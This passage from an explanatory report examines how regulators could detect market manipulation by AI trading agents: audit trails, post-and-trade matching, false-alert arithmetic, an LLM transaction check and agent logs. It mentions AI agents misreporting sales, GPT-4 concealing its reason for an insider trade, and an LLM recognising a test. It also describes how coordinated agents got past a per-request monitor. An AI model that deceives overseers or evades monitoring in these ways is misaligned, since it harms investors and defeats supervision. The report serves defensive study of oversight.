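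A regulator's wishes are hard to infer from its behaviour, which also reflects what it fails to catch. If a regulator punishes one false rumour in 20, an agent could conclude that the regulator doesn't mind the other 19. Brunnermeier expects agents to learn which transactions attract scrutiny. An agent trained to infer a regulator's wishes would have to distinguish tolerance from ignorance, and nobody has shown that a trading agent can do this reliably.

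## How supervisors could detect sentiment manipulation by AI agents

How many false rumours a regulator misses depends largely on which records it can compare. In the Tellwick case, the trades are in the broker's records and the false post is in the social network's.

### What surveillance covers now

In market surveillance, brokers, exchanges and regulators monitor orders, trades and communications to find abuse. Surveillance works best on orders and trades. An exchange has a record of every order sent to its market, including cancelled ones, and a broker has a record of all its own customers' orders and trades. Both use software to look for known patterns, such as an account that trades with itself.

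Traders can spread their orders over several brokers and exchanges, so US regulators combine the records in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades in shares and options. According to the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), it was previously impractical to follow an order from start to finish as brokers split and rerouted it. The CAT gives each customer an anonymous number that is the same at every broker. If someone buys Tellwick shares through three brokers, investigators can see that all the orders came from one buyer.

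Europe has no single equivalent. Investment firms report their trades to national regulators by the end of the next working day, with a code for the client. Brokers and trading venues must also file a suspicious transaction and order report when they reasonably suspect market abuse. These reports can include information that no database holds, such as a customer's remark about a post coming tomorrow, but only if someone at the broker notices something odd.

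Regulators monitor social media much less completely than trading. They read public posts and receive complaints, but US and European regulators have no records of posts comparable to their records of trades. Private chat groups are even harder to monitor. In 2021, the Australian regulator ASIC entered a Telegram group that was organising pump and dumps and warned its members that it could see their trades and identify them.

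Trading records alone may be enough to catch an agent that manipulates by trading heavily, as Zhou and colleagues' simulated wash trader did. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) suggests that surveillance should prioritize abnormal turnover and rapid cycling of orders if further tests confirm that such trading prolongs market stress. The paper's evidence for this is thin. The "manipulator" in its crypto experiment was a program that earned a bonus for trading a lot, so high turnover was built in, and the program's orders had no effect on prices. An agent that manipulates by posting needs only two trades, so a search for high turnover would miss it.

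### Joining posts and trades to one controller

A pump and dump case depends on showing that the same person or group controlled both the posts and the position in the shares. Without that link, a false claim may be a mistake, and a trader who bought before a rumour and sold after it may have been lucky.

Brokers and social networks hold different parts of that evidence. A broker has the customer's name, tax number, bank account and login records. A social network usually has an email address, login records, perhaps a phone number, and a payment card if the account is paid. A card that matches the bank account is strong evidence, but a shared internet address is weak evidence because everyone in a household or university may use the same one.

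In the United States, the SEC can subpoena a social network for basic account details and login records. It generally can't subpoena the network for the text of private messages, which requires a criminal warrant, but it can demand the messages from the people who wrote them.

The audit trail recently became less useful for this kind of matching. In January 2026, the SEC approved removing names, addresses, birth years and tax numbers from the CAT, including those already stored. Regulators who find a suspicious customer number now have to ask a broker who it belongs to. That works well enough when an investigation starts with trades, but an investigator who starts with a name from a social network can't search the CAT for it. They usually can't work out the customer number either, because it is derived from a tax number, which social networks rarely have. They have to pick out suspicious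 customer numbers first, then ask brokers for the customers' names and check for a match.

An account may not be in the name of the person who controls it, either. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for July 2026* (2026) describes an SEC case alleging that 12 defendants made about $92 million by selling shares of a company they secretly controlled. The chief executive had allegedly moved shares to his daughter, then a college student. Both have settled. Searching for posts and trades under the same name would not detect a case like this.

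An agent could make it easier to prove that a brokerage account and a social media account are linked. If the same software has access to both, its records connect them, regardless of whose names the accounts are in.

### From a burst of posts to an investigation

Suppose a supervisor has a feed of public posts as well as the trading records. Tellwick normally gets 20 posts a day, with a standard deviation of 6, and today it gets 80, which is (80 − 20) / 6 = 10 standard deviations above normal. Any real news about a small company can cause a jump this large, so this first step only shows where to look.

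The next step is to test whether the posts are coordinated. One simple measure is the share of post pairs that are nearly identical. If 30 of the 80 posts are close copies of one another, they form 435 similar pairs out of 3,160, or about 14%. The figure might be close to zero on an ordinary day, but also when an LLM has worded every post differently, so the software has to compare behaviour too, such as when the accounts post and which ones repost each other. Honest crowds also share slogans and repost each other, and no threshold cleanly separates them from manipulators.

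The supervisor then lists the customer numbers that bought before the burst and sold into it. Suppose 3,000 customers traded Tellwick that week and 60 fit the pattern. Most of the 60 were probably just early. Comparing several episodes makes it much easier to tell honest traders from manipulators. If an honest trader has a 2% chance of fitting the pattern in any one episode, the chance of fitting it in four particular episodes is 0.02⁴, or about one in six million.

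That calculation assumes the episodes are independent, and for some honest traders they aren't. Someone who specialises in small stocks that are starting to attract attention will fit the pattern repeatedly. A fairer test compares each customer's trades in those episodes with their trades in price rises that had no suspicious posts. If the customer traded just as early in those rises, the posts probably don't explain the timing.

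Supervisors next check company filings, press releases and news reports. If Tellwick announced a contract at 9:00 and the posts began at 9:05, the case is probably over. If there was no announcement, the posts may still be passing on a true rumour, so supervisors have to ask the company. They also check what the posters disclosed, because a short seller who publishes a critical report will look suspicious at every earlier step, even after openly stating a position.

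The remaining cases go to investigators, who can get names from brokers, request account records from the social network, and tell everyone involved to preserve their data. This takes days at best, while the hoaxes described earlier mostly collapsed within an hour. The process would therefore catch manipulators afterwards and perhaps deter others, but it would rarely protect the investors who bought that day.

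### AIMM's test on 33 stock-days

Neela (2025), in *AIMM*, built a system that automates the early steps. For each stock and day it computes a risk score between 0 and 1:

R = 0.25V + 0.15S + 0.20B + 0.20C + 0.20M

V is the volume of posts, S is how positive they are, B is the share of posts from accounts that behave like bots, C is the share of near-identical pairs, and M measures unusual price moves or trading volume. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The system raises an alert when R reaches 0.5.

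Neela tested AIMM on 33 labelled stock-days from eight well-known companies between 2021 and 2024. Only three were labelled as manipulation, one each for GameStop, AMC and BlackBerry, all in the first half of 2021. At its normal threshold, AIMM raised no alerts and so missed all three, though they tended to score higher than the normal days. With the threshold lowered to 0.2, it caught all three without a false alarm, a result Neela calls "suspiciously good".

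AIMM was also tested on very little data. A detector that catches only 37% of cases would still catch three out of three about one time in 20, and zero false alarms in 30 normal days is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9.5%. AIMM's true performance could be worse than these limits suggest, because the 0.2 threshold looked good only after the results were in.

The larger problem is that the social media data were synthetic. Neela could not get Reddit's posts from 2021, so he generated figures to match published descriptions of the meme-stock episodes. Only the prices and trading volumes were real, and they account for 20% of the score. The test therefore largely shows that AIMM can find a pattern its developer put in the data.

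The paper also gives conflicting figures for its most striking result, a warning about GameStop 22 days before the peak on 28 January 2021. In one passage the score rises above 0.55 on several days that month, but in another its maximum for January is 0.45, which is too low for an alert. Until someone resolves the conflict, the early warning should not count as evidence.

The labels are open to doubt. GameStop's buyers were largely real people who said openly what they were doing, and the SEC staff's 2021 report did not conclude that anyone had manipulated the price. A system tuned on such cases may learn to detect popular enthusiasm rather than manipulation. AIMM also has no data on who held the shares, so it can't make the comparison that matters most.

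### Why most alerts would be false

Manipulation is rare compared with ordinary trading, and this causes trouble even for a good detector. Take a market with 5,000 stocks and 250 trading days, which makes 1.25 million stock-days a year, and suppose that manipulators are active on 500 of them. A detector that catches 90% of those days and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest will produce 450 true alerts and about 12,500 false ones. In general, the share of alerts that are true is

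dm / [dm + f(N − m)]

where N is the number of stock-days, m the number with manipulation, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Here it is 3.5%, or about one alert in 29. Each of the other rows changes one thing.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 450 | 12,495 | 3.5% |
| Detector catches every manipulated day | 500 | 12,495 | 3.8% |
| False alarms on 0.1% of days | 450 | 1,250 | 26% |
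| Only the 1,000 smallest stocks, with 400 of the manipulated days | 360 | 2,496 | 13% |
| Ten times as much manipulation | 4,500 | 12,450 | 27% |

Catching more of the manipulation hardly improves the share, while cutting false alarms improves it a lot. Looking only at small stocks also helps, and since false articles seem to move mainly small companies' prices, a supervisor would lose relatively little by doing so. The last row may describe future conditions. In *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*, Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan says he expects people who already manipulate markets to use AI to do it better. More manipulation would make each alert more likely to be true.

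The starting case produces about 52 alerts per trading day. If an analyst can dismiss a typical false alert in an hour, seven or eight people could keep up. Full investigations would be harder to keep up with. The SEC already received 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in its 2025 financial year, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The following year, it filed 235 standalone enforcement actions of all kinds, so even the 450 true alerts would be more than it could take to court.

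A second test can filter out many of the false alerts. If the comparison with trading positions kept 80% of the true alerts and only 2% of the false ones, 360 true and 250 false alerts would remain, so more than half would be real. But this requires the two tests to be wrong for different reasons. Genuine excitement about a stock produces both a burst of posts and a lot of people selling at a profit. If a fifth of the false alerts passed the second test for that reason, about 2,500 would remain, and only 13% of the remaining alerts would be real.

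Schemes that last several days are easier to catch than the table implies. A strict detector that catches only 30% of manipulated days has an 83% chance of catching a five-day scheme at least once, provided its misses are independent from day to day. A supervisor could therefore accept a lower daily detection rate in return for far fewer false alarms.

AIMM's test included only 30 normal days, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 9.5%. By the same arithmetic, that rate would produce nearly 119,000 false alerts a year.

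### Checking each transaction on its own

Brokers and crypto wallets could instead check an agent's requests before they go through. Li and colleagues tested such a check on their virtual exchange in September 2026. They instructed ten agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, to play adversarial roles. They ran the market eight times for 72 rounds, with the check on in four of the runs.

The check was another LLM, which could allow, flag or block each request. Flagged requests still went ahead. The LLM received the proposed trade and a little of the agent's recent history, including up to five of that agent's messages. It did not receive other agents' messages and could not stop anyone from posting.

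The check blocked 503 of 5,435 requests. It classified 2,878 as suspicious, so it left more than four-fifths of those unblocked. It stopped 46% of the requests it classed as pump and dump, but only 11% of those it classed as coordinated manipulation. These percentages don't measure accuracy, because the same software chose both the category and the verdict. The difference still makes sense, because a sale by a token's creator looks suspicious by itself, whereas coordination involves several agents, and the check never received most of their messages.

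In the run that Li and colleagues reconstruct in detail, one agent launched a token, another promoted it and a third bought it because of the promotion. The check blocked several of the organisers' attempts to sell, but the messages continued. Much later, the creator's holding fell to zero in a round where the check flagged a request but did not block it. The check judged one request at a time, while the pattern was spread over three agents and more than 50 rounds.

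Li and colleagues suggest that the system should keep a record of a blocked request and let it affect how later ones are treated, including those from other agents involved. This seems sensible when a token's creator keeps trying to sell. But an agent blocked by mistake would also stay under suspicion, so someone would have to decide when to delete the record.

The study tested only one version of the check, so its results don't show how well a better one would work. The natural next experiment would be to test a check that receives everyone's messages.

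### Logs and identifiers for agents

An agent's software can record its instructions, everything it read, every tool it used, and every post and order, with the time of each. Such a log could give supervisors better evidence than most fraud investigations have had, since a human manipulator may never write down a plan. In the Tellwick case, it could show that the agent bought the shares, did not search for news, wrote that a contract existed, and then sold, and that the owner's only instruction was to make money.

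A useful log would give each decision a number and attach it to the resulting post, order and trade. Li and colleagues controlled their whole market but still could not prove which request had emptied the creator's account, because their records had no identifier linking a request to the resulting change in holdings. They also had no confirmation that messages had arrived.

Investigators should trust the records of an agent's actions more than the agent's explanation of them. Two of the organisers on the virtual exchange announced sales that had not taken place, and GPT-4 hid the reason for its insider trade in the 2023 experiment. Even when an LLM isn't being deceptive, its explanation can differ from what influenced its decision.

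An agent's owner can edit a log kept on their own computer. To make such changes detectable, the agent's software could send the broker a fingerprint of each entry, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the entry later. The broker would not learn what the entry contained. This method would not detect entries that the owner had left out from the start.

Identifiers would also help supervisors tell copies of one program from conspiring traders. Barton and colleagues saw 1,544 accounts buy the same token within an hour, which might look like a conspiracy in ordinary trading records. If every order carried the name and version of the agent that sent it, a supervisor would see at once that the agents were copies. The identifier should also lead to the owner, because the average owner on Moltbook had 88 agents, which would otherwise look like 88 independent traders.

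EU transaction reports already have a field for the algorithm behind an investment decision, but it covers only algorithms inside the investment firm. When a customer's own agent sends the order, the report names only the customer. India has gone further by requiring orders from retail trading algorithms to carry an identifier from the exchange, under rules that its regulator, SEBI, issued in 2025. Customers who write their own programs have to register them only above ten orders a second, a threshold set by the exchanges. That threshold is reasonable for programs that might overload a market, but an agent that buys once, posts about the stock and sells once would be far below it.

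Dishonest owners could leave the identifier off. When an agent connects through a broker's official channel, the broker can attach the identifier automatically, so the owner doesn't have to remember to add it and has less opportunity to conceal the agent.

### Testing an agent with and without a posting channel

Investigators who have a copy of the agent can also rerun it, which they cannot do with a human suspect. They could run it in a simulated market many times with a social media account and many times without one. In a third set of runs, the account should appear to the agent to work, but no simulated investor should receive its posts. If the agent earns more only when investors receive the posts, the extra profit comes from their reaction. If it earns the same extra profit when no investor receives them, having the account must have changed its trading in some other way.

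Such a test needs many runs. With 180 trials in each condition, Byrd could not rule out luck as the cause of a $270 difference. If results vary as much as Byrd's did, a test would need about 750 trials in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Running every condition on the same simulated days would probably reduce that number, because good and bad days would affect all conditions equally.

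The result would show what the agent tends to do, but supervisors would still need the log to establish what it did with Tellwick. They would also need a copy of the version that made the trade. An agent that keeps learning may have changed since then, and a company that hosts an LLM may have replaced it. Brokers or developers would therefore need to save the version in use, which is simple for a small RL program and harder for an agent built on someone else's model. An LLM may also recognise the test, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

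### What regulators have and what they plan

The most relevant US initiative is the Retail Fraud Working Group, which the SEC (2026) announced on 7 July. It draws staff and resources from across the agency to look for fraud against small investors, including pump-and-dump schemes, and to generate cases without waiting for complaints. According to Morrison Foerster, it will use the agency's data and technology and coordinate with foreign regulators. Finance Magnates' *SEC Brings Back Its Retail Fraud Squad After Years Dormant* reports that a group of the same name existed during the first Trump administration and then became inactive. The new group is too recent to have a record, and its remit is fraud in general, of which false sentiment is a small part.

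The SEC is also rebuilding the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) describes a November proposal to take over the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations that now run it and to fund it with money from Congress. Comments are open until 25 January 2027. Atkins estimated in an August letter that the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027 (*SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026).

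The dispute is mostly about cost and control, and firms would report substantially the same data as before. The proposal would require most clocks that time-stamp trades to be within 50 milliseconds of the federal standard, which is far more precise than necessary for comparing a trade with a post. Legis1's account of the proposal describes no provision that would add a link to social media or a marker for AI agents.

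FINRA monitors trading across US markets and can demand records from its member firms, but not from social networks. It recently suggested that firms keep detailed logs of AI agents' activity, which is probably the closest thing the United States has to an evidence standard for agents.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) receives suspicious transaction reports and runs its own surveillance on firms' trade reports. In 2024 it held a "TechSprint" in which teams tested AI methods for detecting more complex market abuse. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) mostly coordinates national regulators. Its 2025 guidelines on detecting abuse in crypto markets take account of how heavily those markets rely on social media. The EU's Listing Act also provides for national regulators to share order data, which should help when someone trades the same share in several countries.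 None of these measures automatically links social media posts to trading positions.

Since 2023, brokers in Hong Kong have had to attach a client number to orders in listed shares, and the regulator can look up the name behind it. An investigator who knows a poster's name could therefore search for that person's trades directly, which the US audit trail no longer allows.

### Privacy, offshore accounts and honest posters

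Members of Congress had good reasons to want personal data out of the audit trail, since a database with the names and trades of every US investor would be an attractive target for hackers. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to Atkins in February about its long-standing concerns over personal information and weak cybersecurity. The SEC asks in *Seeking Public Input on the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) how to balance privacy and civil liberties against what regulators need.

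Employees can also leak data. Morrison Foerster reports that an SEC employee, now retired, looked up an active investigation without permission and let her adult son see it. He photographed the screen and posted a picture on X. If the files had linked people's trades to their pseudonymous posts, a similar leak could have exposed both what someone owned and what they had written under another name.

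Much of the detection process can run without names, which is a reason to identify people only at the last step. Software can count posts, compare accounts and find suspicious customer numbers without identifying anyone. If each of the 12,495 false alerts in the example involved 50 social media accounts, naming everyone at the first step would add about 625,000 entries a year to government files, many of them for people who were only excited about a stock.

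Offshore accounts make these methods less effective. If a foreign broker pools its clients' orders in one account at a US broker, the audit trail can show the foreign broker as the customer. The SEC then has to ask a regulator in that country for the client's name. Most major regulators have agreed to help one another, but answers can take months and some countries cooperate poorly. Derrick, in *SEC announces cross-border task force to combat fraud*, describes an SEC task force that will target foreign pump-and-dump schemes and the intermediaries that give them access to US markets. Pressuring the intermediaries may work better than pursuing clients, since a US broker can refuse to deal with a foreign firm that won't identify its customers.

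Crypto has the reverse problem. Anyone can follow trades on a public blockchain from wallet to wallet, but the blockchain doesn't record who owns the wallets. Investigators usually get a name only when the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities.

Mistaken inquiries harm people who have done nothing wrong. If a broker freezes an account during an inquiry, an honest customer may be unable to sell, and investors who expect an inquiry whenever they praise a small company may stop writing about it. Critics of a company are especially likely to come under suspicion, because short sellers nearly always hold a position when they publish. A profit also doesn't prove who wrote a post. Every Tellwick shareholder gains when somebody else invents a contract, so a stranger who happened to sell that afternoon could look like the owner of the agent that posted the claim.
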